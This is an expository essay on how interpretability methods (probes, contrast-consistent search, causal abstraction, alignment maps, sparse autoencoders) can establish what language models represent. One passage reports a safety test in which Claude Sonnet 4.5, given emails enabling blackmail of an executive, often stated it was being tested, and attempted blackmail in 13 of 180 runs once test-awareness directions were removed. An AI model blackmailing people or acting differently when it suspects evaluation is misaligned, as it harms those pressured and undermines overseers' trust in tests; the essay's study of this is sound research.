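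A probe alone also can't show that a network misrepresents something. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. A probe that decodes "verb" from the activations could itself be mistaken, but if changing the activations to indicate a noun makes BERT accept the sentence, the mistake was probably in the activations. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates the general point with a person whose prism glasses make them reach left for an object on their right. Their internal states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so statistical dependence alone doesn't justify calling those states wrong.

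*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts almost the same information condition and something close to the use condition, but rejects the third, misrepresentation. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure as representation explains success, and the paper replies that neither explains anything by itself. Suppose the same-or-different network wrongly records both pairs as matching when neither does. The two errors cancel, and the network correctly outputs True. An error in the activations therefore need not cause an error in the output, but the possibility of error still matters. Without it, a state that responds to near-matches as well as matches would count as an accurate record of near-matches, never as a faulty record of matches.

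Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a state's content depends on both its causes and its effects. A probe can show that a state responds to two items that differ only slightly. To find out whether the network treats the two items as equal, researchers have to trace that state's effects through the later layers.

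## Can a variable be picked out by its role alone?

Training a probe requires labels, and nobody has labels for what a language model knows. A researcher may know that a statement is true, but the model may get it wrong, and on some questions the model may know more than the researcher. One alternative is to describe how a record of knowledge would behave and search the activations for something that behaves that way. Like a Ramsey sentence, this description specifies something only by its role, so the search is sure to find knowledge only if nothing else fits the description equally well.

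### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turned each into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They recorded the model's activations φ(x) for each text and trained a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), whose output is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Here θ is a direction, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

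Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels. It chooses θ and b to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two readings add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text. The second term, the square of the smaller reading, penalises this solution. Readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two readings of 0.5 give 0.25. The second term would not be enough alone, because a probe could minimise it by giving 0 to every text.

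The direction that separates texts ending in "Yes" from texts ending in "No" fits this description perfectly but is useless. Burns and colleagues removed it by subtracting the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their evaluation, they tried both and kept the more accurate one, although they described a way to choose without labels, using conjunctions.

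CCS gave promising results on the models of 2022. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to induce errors by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe apparently detected something that the misleading examples had not changed.

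### The arbitrary-feature theorem

Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to be consistent in this way. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be consistent in the same way.

Let h be a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It might assign 1 to every question with an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term of the loss is then

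[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

The second term is the square of the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q). One of these is always 0, so this term is 0 too. CCS answers a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), both of which equal h(q). The probe therefore has a perfect score, but its output depends only on whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any rule, we can make a new probe that follows the rule by replacing p with 1 − p for both texts wherever the original probe's answer differs from the rule's. The new probe has the same loss, provided that the second term treats readings near 1 like readings near 0, as it does in a corrected version of the loss.

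As in Newman's objection, the description is satisfied because we are free to construct something that satisfies it. But the theorems allow any function from texts to readings, whereas CCS allows only linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express an arbitrary rule, and that training might not find the rule even if the probe can express it. The theorems therefore show that the loss does not single out knowledge, but they do not settle whether the restriction to linear probes does.

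### Irrelevant words and Alice's opinion

To find out, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the texts. In one experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla read film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the examples and "Shed" to the other half. CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data had mostly sorted the reviews correctly without these words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. The standard methods mostly sorted the examples by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values.

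A more realistic experiment added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random. All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, which had further training to follow instructions, the effect was clear only after Alice's opinion was repeated several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have found something simpler than a record of Alice's beliefs, a variable that marks only whether two words in the text are the same. Each text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the final claim. A direction that marks whether the two words match would give high readings to exactly one text in each pair, and so would fit the description perfectly.

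In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The standard methods stayed accurate on both.

These distractions are artificial, and the search often finds the right answers without them. Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the direction along which the activations vary most and ignores consistency, yet it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that both find whatever difference is most prominent once the "Yes" and "No" endings have been removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as relying on an implicit assumption that the second most prominent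 feature is knowledge. That may be true for a particular set of questions, but prominence is not part of the role.

### Four conditions for belief

A fuller description of a variable's role might rule out other candidates. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

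Accuracy means that the statements the state marks as true are mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone cannot identify a belief, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to check online and that most Westerners believe. Even simpler coincidences have misled researchers. Probes from a 2023 study were over 80% accurate on common facts, but the training sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

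Coherence extends the idea behind CCS by requiring the readings to roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If a model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Testing this doesn't require knowing any of the answers, but the opinions of most Westerners are also fairly coherent, so readings that pass could reflect those opinions rather than the truth.

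Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works on every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If it holds, researchers can check a probe on known facts and then use it on questions whose answers they do not know. Work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, cited by Herrmann and Levinstein, provides some evidence against uniformity. They found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between plain and negated sentences.

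The last condition is that the model has to use the state as one uses a belief when it produces text. If a model marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, reversing the mark should make its advice for a rainy day worse. This is harder to test than the use of a grammatical category. A model that has marked a noun as plural should follow it with "are", whereas true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, which produce different text.

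Herrmann and Levinstein want the conditions to identify states that are useful to researchers as well as states that function as beliefs, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might represent truth in different places for different kinds of sentence, and it would then fail the uniformity condition for as long as nobody could predict where. If someone worked out the pattern, the model might pass without having changed. This is reasonable in a standard for useful measurement, but a claim about what the network contains should not depend on our methods.

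### Does the longer description have one realiser?

The four conditions exclude "Banana", which is inaccurate about reviews and irrelevant to most other subjects. They are less effective at excluding a record of what some group believes, which could be accurate on settled questions, coherent, and uniform across every subject the group has opinions on. The model would probably use such a record too. Farquhar and colleagues argue that anything trained to predict text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

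The two records differ mainly in how the model uses them. A record of a group's opinions should matter most when the model is predicting what the group's members would write, and the model's own belief should matter whoever is speaking. We can look for this difference on questions where the group is known to be wrong. But researchers would most like to know what a model believes on questions such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, where they have no agreed answers to check either record against.

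One could apply Lewis's later view of similar realisers question by question, counting as true whatever holds of every candidate. If every candidate marks "Paris is in France" as true, we can say the model believes it without choosing a candidate. If the candidates differ on a claim about Keynes, there may be no fact about whether the model believes that claim.

### A role from neuroscience

Another approach is to find a candidate by one part of a role and test it against the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) did this with a role that neuroscientists had already described. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and we become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. We can report what is in the workspace, deliberately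 bring things into it, reason with them, and use them for many purposes. Routine processing goes on without the workspace.

The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, started with report. They calculated how a small change in the activations h at layer l would affect those at the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts and over current and later positions in the text:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

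Multiplying Jₗ by the table the model uses to turn final activations into word scores gives one direction for each word (or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens. The patterns that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, form the J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

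The construction therefore guaranteed some link with report, but the other parts of the role could have failed to hold. Most of the tests swapped one word's direction for another's during a run, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Part of the role | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of an item, such as a sport, then swap in another before it answers | The new item was among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
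| Deliberate control | Ask it to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence | The right word often appeared in the J-space, and almost never did without the instruction |
| Reasoning | Swap an unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about the legs of an animal that spins webs | The answer changed to match in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model |
| Many uses | Make the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in questions about capitals, languages and so on | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap |
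| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model deals with a Spanish passage | It named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author, but continued the passage in Spanish |

To test whether a direction outside the J-space would work as well, Gurnee and colleagues also split each concept's activation pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. In the report test, swapping the inside part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the outside part in 5%, though the outside part carried about 93% of the pattern's variance. In the reasoning test, the success rates were 61% and 28%, and the outside part's rate fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

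The researchers also tested some of the theory's claims about structure. The J-space carried meaningful content only in a band of middle layers, held few unrelated items at once, and had an unusually strong influence on later components. They did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes. They also did not find the recurrent loops through which the brain's workspace is supposed to send information back, since a language model passes information in one direction through its layers. According to the theory, one interpretation of an ambiguous stimulus suddenly enters the workspace in place of the others. When the researchers blended the names of two countries, the middle layers settled sharply on one of them, but they consider it unclear whether this is the same phenomenon. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

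The evidence is stronger for some parts of the role than for others. The case for reasoning is strong, but a swap that works in 76 of 192 trials is modest support for the claim that one record serves many purposes, even if most of the failures involved concepts that were barely present in the J-space beforehand. The claim of selectivity, that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, could also become circular. The researchers suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that do not depend on the J-space, which would make the claim true by definition. Their main tests avoid this problem because continuing a passage seems more routine than naming an author who wrote in its language, regardless of whether either task depends on the J-space.

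The researchers also did not fix every test in advance. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. It helps that people who know the role well were asking for evidence, but a replication with tests chosen beforehand would be more convincing.

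Even if something in the model fills the role, it is probably not exactly the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the workspace only approximately. It has directions only for single words or pieces of words, and the limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary. But different versions of the lens gave similar results, so the candidates seem to be near-realisers that largely overlap, which a record of the truth and a record of Alice's opinion do not.

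The lens also offers a new way to look, without labels, for what a model treats as false. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that provided a reason and the means to blackmail an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before it replied. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the output stated that the model was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. This is not surprising, since the directions were chosen for their influence on output. Attempts at blackmail also rose from none in 180 runs to 13, and this change in behavior is better evidence of use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. The experiment did not test whether the same directions mark falsehood on other subjects, or whether they give opposite readings for a statement and its negation.

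## Does changing the activations show that the variable is there?

To test whether the later layers use a variable that a probe can read, researchers change the variable during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. A match is evidence that the variable is there, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much freedom the researchers had in choosing what to change.

### Interchange interventions

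An interchange intervention copies part of a network's internal state from one run, the source, into another, the base. Suppose we think the same-or-different network follows the obvious algorithm, which judges each pair separately and then compares the results. In the base run, we give the network A, B, C, C, where only the last pair match, so the correct output is False. In the source run, we give it D, D, E, F, where only the first pair match. We then copy the part of the internal state that supposedly records whether the first pair match from the source into the base. The algorithm would now have "match" for both pairs, so the output should become True.

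Copying the state must also leave the network's output unchanged when the algorithm's output would stay the same. If the source is G, H, E, F, its first two items differ, as they do in the base, so the output should stay False. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm would. Guessing scores 50% if the two outputs are equally common.

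Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show how this works. In a simplified version, each item is 0 or 1, and the first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. If the first pair match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. Copying both neurons therefore always produces the right output, but copying h₁ alone sometimes does not. For example, the base 1, 0, 1, 0 has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and its output is True. A source that begins 0, 1 also has a first pair that differ, so the output should not change. But h₁ is 0 in that source, so copying it alone leaves both neurons at 0, as if the first pair matched, and the output becomes False. It takes both neurons to record whether the first pair match.

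### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

The general theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm A is a causal abstraction of a network N if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, so that

τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, Run gives all the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its values, or translate the intervention and make it on the algorithm.

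*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not show where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction shows this by assigning each variable its own group of neurons, as with h₁ and h₂ above.

Training rarely produces such tidy groups. Let a be 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and let b be the same for the last pair. A trained layer might contain the neurons

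u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2

Each neuron mixes the two records. If a = 1 and b = 0 in the base and both are 0 in the source, copying only u from the source into the base gives the layer a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, values that don't record anything. Rotating the axes by 45° recovers a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, and we can then replace a without changing b.

An alignment map φ is an invertible function, such as a rotation, that turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. We assign some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variable, replace their values with those from the source, and use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations.

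Researchers usually allow rotations because a rotation loses no information and the next layer's weighted sums can use a direction that combines several neurons as easily as a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues report that the original study of the trained same-or-different network found no alignment using groups of neurons but found one after a rotation.

The usual method of finding a rotation is distributed alignment search. Researchers decide how many coordinates each variable gets, then train φ so that the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The search therefore selects whichever map produces this match. This is reasonable if few maps could produce it, but not if some map always can.

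### A map for every algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

1. We can put the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
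3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there are activations that would make the network give that answer, with no tie for first place.
4. The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Texts and digital images satisfy the first. The researchers prove that the second holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when the weights are random and the calculations have unlimited precision. They also ran a trained same-or-different network on 1,280,000 random inputs and found that no two produced the same activations.

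To see why the theorem holds, suppose we number the inputs. A layer's activations identify the input, so we can choose a φ that puts the input's number in every coordinate. With two coordinates, input 12 becomes (12, 12) and input 7 becomes (7, 7). We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's variable. We can calculate the variable's value from that coordinate, whatever the variable is, because the coordinate identifies the input.

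Now we copy the first coordinate from input 7 into the run on input 12, which gives (7, 12). No input produces this combination by itself, so we can still choose which activations φ⁻¹ maps it to. The combination identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activations make the network produce that output. There are infinitely many such sets of activations, because a small enough change to the activations leaves the output the same. We pick a set we have not used yet and let φ⁻¹ map (7, 12) to it. If we do this for every combination, every swap gives the right output.

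The map is in effect a table of correct answers. As with Newman's objection, the claim is true because we can construct whatever it requires. An algorithm that records whether each pair matches and one that only counts the matching pairs both align perfectly with the same network, although only the first algorithm has a separate record of the first pair.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

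The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. The researchers therefore tried three kinds of map on a same-or-different network with three layers of 16 neurons. The first just selected neurons, the second was linear (essentially a rotation), and the third was a reversible neural network, which can transform the activations in complicated, nonlinear ways.

With linear maps, the accuracy of the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, but the nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. Whether we conclude that the network no longer keeps separate records by the third layer therefore depends on which maps we allow.

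The researchers then tried a network with random weights, which had not learned the task. Their most complex map still achieved over 80% accuracy. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The map could do this because every run that counted towards the score contained a swap, which let the map supply answers that the network could not compute. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

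They found the same with Pythia, a family of language models available at different stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one hidden variable is whether the names come in the same order the second time (Juana, Kristi, Juana, Kristi) or the reverse order (Juana, Kristi, Kristi, Juana). Only the two largest of four models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained versions of all four. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every stage. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five retrained versions of this model, they failed to find an alignment for one.

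Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only once the largest model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. This suggests that linear maps are better at detecting what a network has learned. The researchers share that intuition but admit they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

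The researchers found no map that worked for one algorithm for the same-or-different task. This algorithm copies the first item, then does all the comparing in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50%, although the theorem suggests that some map should work. The researchers think that their reversible network was not powerful enough. When they trained it on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them, but with 1,280,000 it never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples. They also found that the network being studied gives two inputs very similar activations if the same pairs match in both. In the third layer, the closest activations from such inputs were about 45 times closer together than the closest ones from inputs that differed in which pairs matched. For the raw inputs, the ratio was about two. The first item can therefore still be recovered in principle, but only by a map that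 can separate nearly identical activations.

This failure shows that a powerful but limited map does not fit everything, which could be encouraging. But the same kind of map found the two match records in a network that had learned nothing, so its successes are not good evidence that a network has learned a variable.

### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers encountered a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. According to Geiger and colleagues, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that loose definitions of implementing a computation make implementation trivial. Suppose a program goes through state 1, state 2 and state 1 again, while a rock warming in the sun passes through three temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures "state 1" and the second "state 2", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. With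 other labels, we could count the rock as running any other program of the same length.

One can object that these labels describe only what the rock did, not what it would have done with another input. In the 1990s David Chalmers proposed a stricter definition, in which separate parts of the system must correspond to separate parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

The theorem is harder to dismiss because its maps meet such demands. Each variable has its own coordinates, and the match covers what would happen after every swap. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider it a stronger triviality argument than the older ones. It is weaker in another respect, because it applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. Alignment can still show that a network does not implement an algorithm for a different task. But researchers mostly want to choose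 between algorithms for the same task, and unrestricted alignment cannot help them choose.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if any map, however complicated, aligns the two. Such a map at least lets a researcher, in principle, control the network through the algorithm's variables and change one variable without disturbing the others. They also say that reversible neural networks could not learn the maps in question, but this is true only of the algorithm that copies the first item.

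They deny, however, that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does and want to predict what it will do with other inputs, or after further training. If a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child follows the obvious algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down too. If the child fails, the state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within a narrower range of things. A map that only lists the right answers for shapes and faces gives us no basis for predicting how the child will do with arrows.

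The same preference for prediction could justify saying that a network misrepresents something, such as an unequal pair that it treats as equal. The algorithm that matches this network perfectly has a variable for "equal, or this particular pair". Geiger and colleagues suggest that "equal" may still explain more, because simpler algorithms may predict better.

There is some evidence that requiring maps to predict new cases separates good maps from bad ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports an experiment in which maps for the largest Pythia model were trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with another. Even complex maps failed for the untrained version of the model, while for the trained version nonlinear maps were perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. Geiger and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which variables located with linear maps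 helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

But this alone does not justify a claim about what exists in the network. The theorem guarantees that for any network that solves the task, there is a map that works for all the names at once, so it is still trivial to say that some map aligns the algorithm with the network. If a map trained on some names fails on others, the training did not find the general map, but that map still exists.

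The claim that a map fitted to some names also works on others is different, because it can easily be false. If it is true, a good explanation is that the network records the order of the names in the same way whatever the names are, and that its later layers also read this record in the same way. Generalisation is evidence for this substantial claim about what the network contains, but other explanations have to be ruled out.

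One of Geiger and colleagues' own examples is a circuit with two hidden variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is whether the first pair of items match. D₂ is the answer to the whole task, which the circuit computes directly from the four items, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit uses D₁. But we can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, which is always the same as whether the last pair match. If we change B₁ and hold B₂ fixed, D₂ has to change, so the output changes exactly as the obvious algorithm requires. The circuit therefore implements that algorithm by Geiger and colleagues' definition. They acknowledge the intuition that it doesn't really implement it, and attribute this intuition to our sense of what makes a good explanation.

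New inputs would not necessarily reveal the problem. If D₁ and D₂ are also correct for arrows, every swap will work for arrows too, even though the circuit still doesn't use D₁. D₁ fails Harding's second condition, that the system use the information. We can test this directly by changing only D₁, which has no effect on the output.

Restricting φ to linear maps also excludes this case. Changing D₁ from "match" to "differ" would have to raise D₂ when it is low and lower it when it is high. A swap along a fixed direction cannot do both, because it moves D₂ by the same amount in each case.

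### Misleading directions

Linear maps can mislead in other ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues summarise a dispute that began in 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion". A swap along a direction may change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. For example, the direction may combine one part that varies with the variable but doesn't affect the output, and another that could affect the output but normally stays at zero. The swap uses the first part to switch on the second, so the output changes as predicted, although neither part carries the variable's effect on the output in an ordinary run.

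Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention isn't inherently wrong because it uses directions that the later layers ignore. Whether the result is an illusion depends on how one defines a cause, and the explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once people say what they want the explanation for.

That seems right for someone who wants to control the network. But the claim that a network records whether the first pair match describes what the network does when nobody interferes, and a pathway that only the swap activates is not evidence for that claim. Such an illusion also does not show that the network lacks the variable, because the network may encode it in another direction.

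Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, extend the worry to pathways that are active in ordinary runs. They imagine a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron with no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Its value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. An alignment map can still use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb.

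To see how, let g be the value of the new neuron and n the position along the verb direction, where a negative n produces "is" and a positive n produces "are". Suppose n = −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The coordinate along the halfway direction is (g + n)/√2. If we copy it from the woman sentence into the man sentence and leave the perpendicular coordinate alone, n becomes

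−0.5 + (1 − (−1))/2 = 0.5

The model now writes "are". In the unmodified model, the subject's gender is unrelated to whether the verb is plural, but this result makes it look as if gender controls it. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

This particular parasite would be easy to detect. The imagined rule requires "are" after "the woman", but the unmodified model writes "is", so its ordinary outputs refute the rule. Copying the two components separately would also reveal the parasite, because the gender neuron has no effect on its own and n is the same in both sentences. This is harder in a real network, because we do not know the components in advance and there are infinitely many ways to split a direction in two.

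Sutter and colleagues report that the problem also occurs in real language models. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found parasite features with distributed alignment search on two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. They conclude that behaving like the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to describe the network faithfully. Their definition of a parasite requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network, and they concede that it is hard to say exactly what that means, so people may disagree about whether a given direction is a parasite.

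### When several explanations fit

One way to try to avoid these problems is to look only at neurons, without translating the activations. Méloux and colleagues tested this approach on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. They asked which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses to reach its answer.

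They tried two strategies. One first looks for a circuit that gives the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, and then interprets its neurons as logic gates. The other starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that pass the interchange tests for its variables. Neither the location nor the interpretation was unique under either strategy:

| Strategy | What was not unique | Result in the XOR network |
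|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | The circuit | 85 circuits gave perfect answers |
| Circuit first | The interpretation of a circuit | Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average |
| Algorithm first | The algorithm | Both of the algorithms tested aligned perfectly |
| Algorithm first | The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect alignments in total, with several for each algorithm |

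As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

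These are tiny networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that more than one alignment map can connect the same network to the same algorithm.

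Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This is too strict for existence claims. If two groups of neurons both pass the tests for a variable, both may realise its role, which does not make the claim that the variable exists false. Even two different algorithms need not conflict about what exists, because a network could compute the variables of both. They conflict if each is supposed to be the only way the network gets the answer.

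A more serious problem is that several interpretations can fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. Both readings fit, so we cannot tell from the activations alone which gate it is. If the next layer responds differently to all three values, the neuron probably represents the number of inputs that are 1, rather than either gate.

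Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity would solve the problem, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several independent kinds of test. They also raise the possibility that a unique explanation is not achievable. Physicists can describe the same motions with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which seem to posit different things but make identical predictions. The comparison is imperfect, because two proposals about a network may predict the same result for every swap a researcher has tried but different results for one that nobody has tried, such as changing D₁ alone.

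## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders in the network or made by the method?

The tests for causal abstraction start from an algorithm, so researchers have to propose the variables before looking for them. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidates, often tens of thousands, from the activations alone, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. The list could reveal variables that nobody had thought of, but it could also reflect how the autoencoder learns.

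### Superposition

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are present.

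Interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. Suppose a single neuron has the activation h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the nonnegative strengths of two features. Then h equals f₁ when only the first feature is present and −f₂ when only the second is. If each feature occurs independently on one input in 100, both occur on only one in 10,000, so max(0, h) and max(0, −h) recover the two strengths almost perfectly. A linear readout of either feature also responds to the other, and even the best one leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained.

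A neuron that responds to several things is not enough to establish superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons also mix features whose directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons, as in the example of the two match records that needed a rotation of 45°.

### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder has a layer of m units, usually many more than the number of activations it receives. Each unit has an activation zᵢ, which is never negative, and a direction dᵢ. The autoencoder computes the zᵢ from the network's activations h and then rebuilds h as

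ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real and the rebuilt activations. S(z) measures how much the units are active, for instance by adding up their activations, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with so many units could copy the activations. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k most active units on each input.

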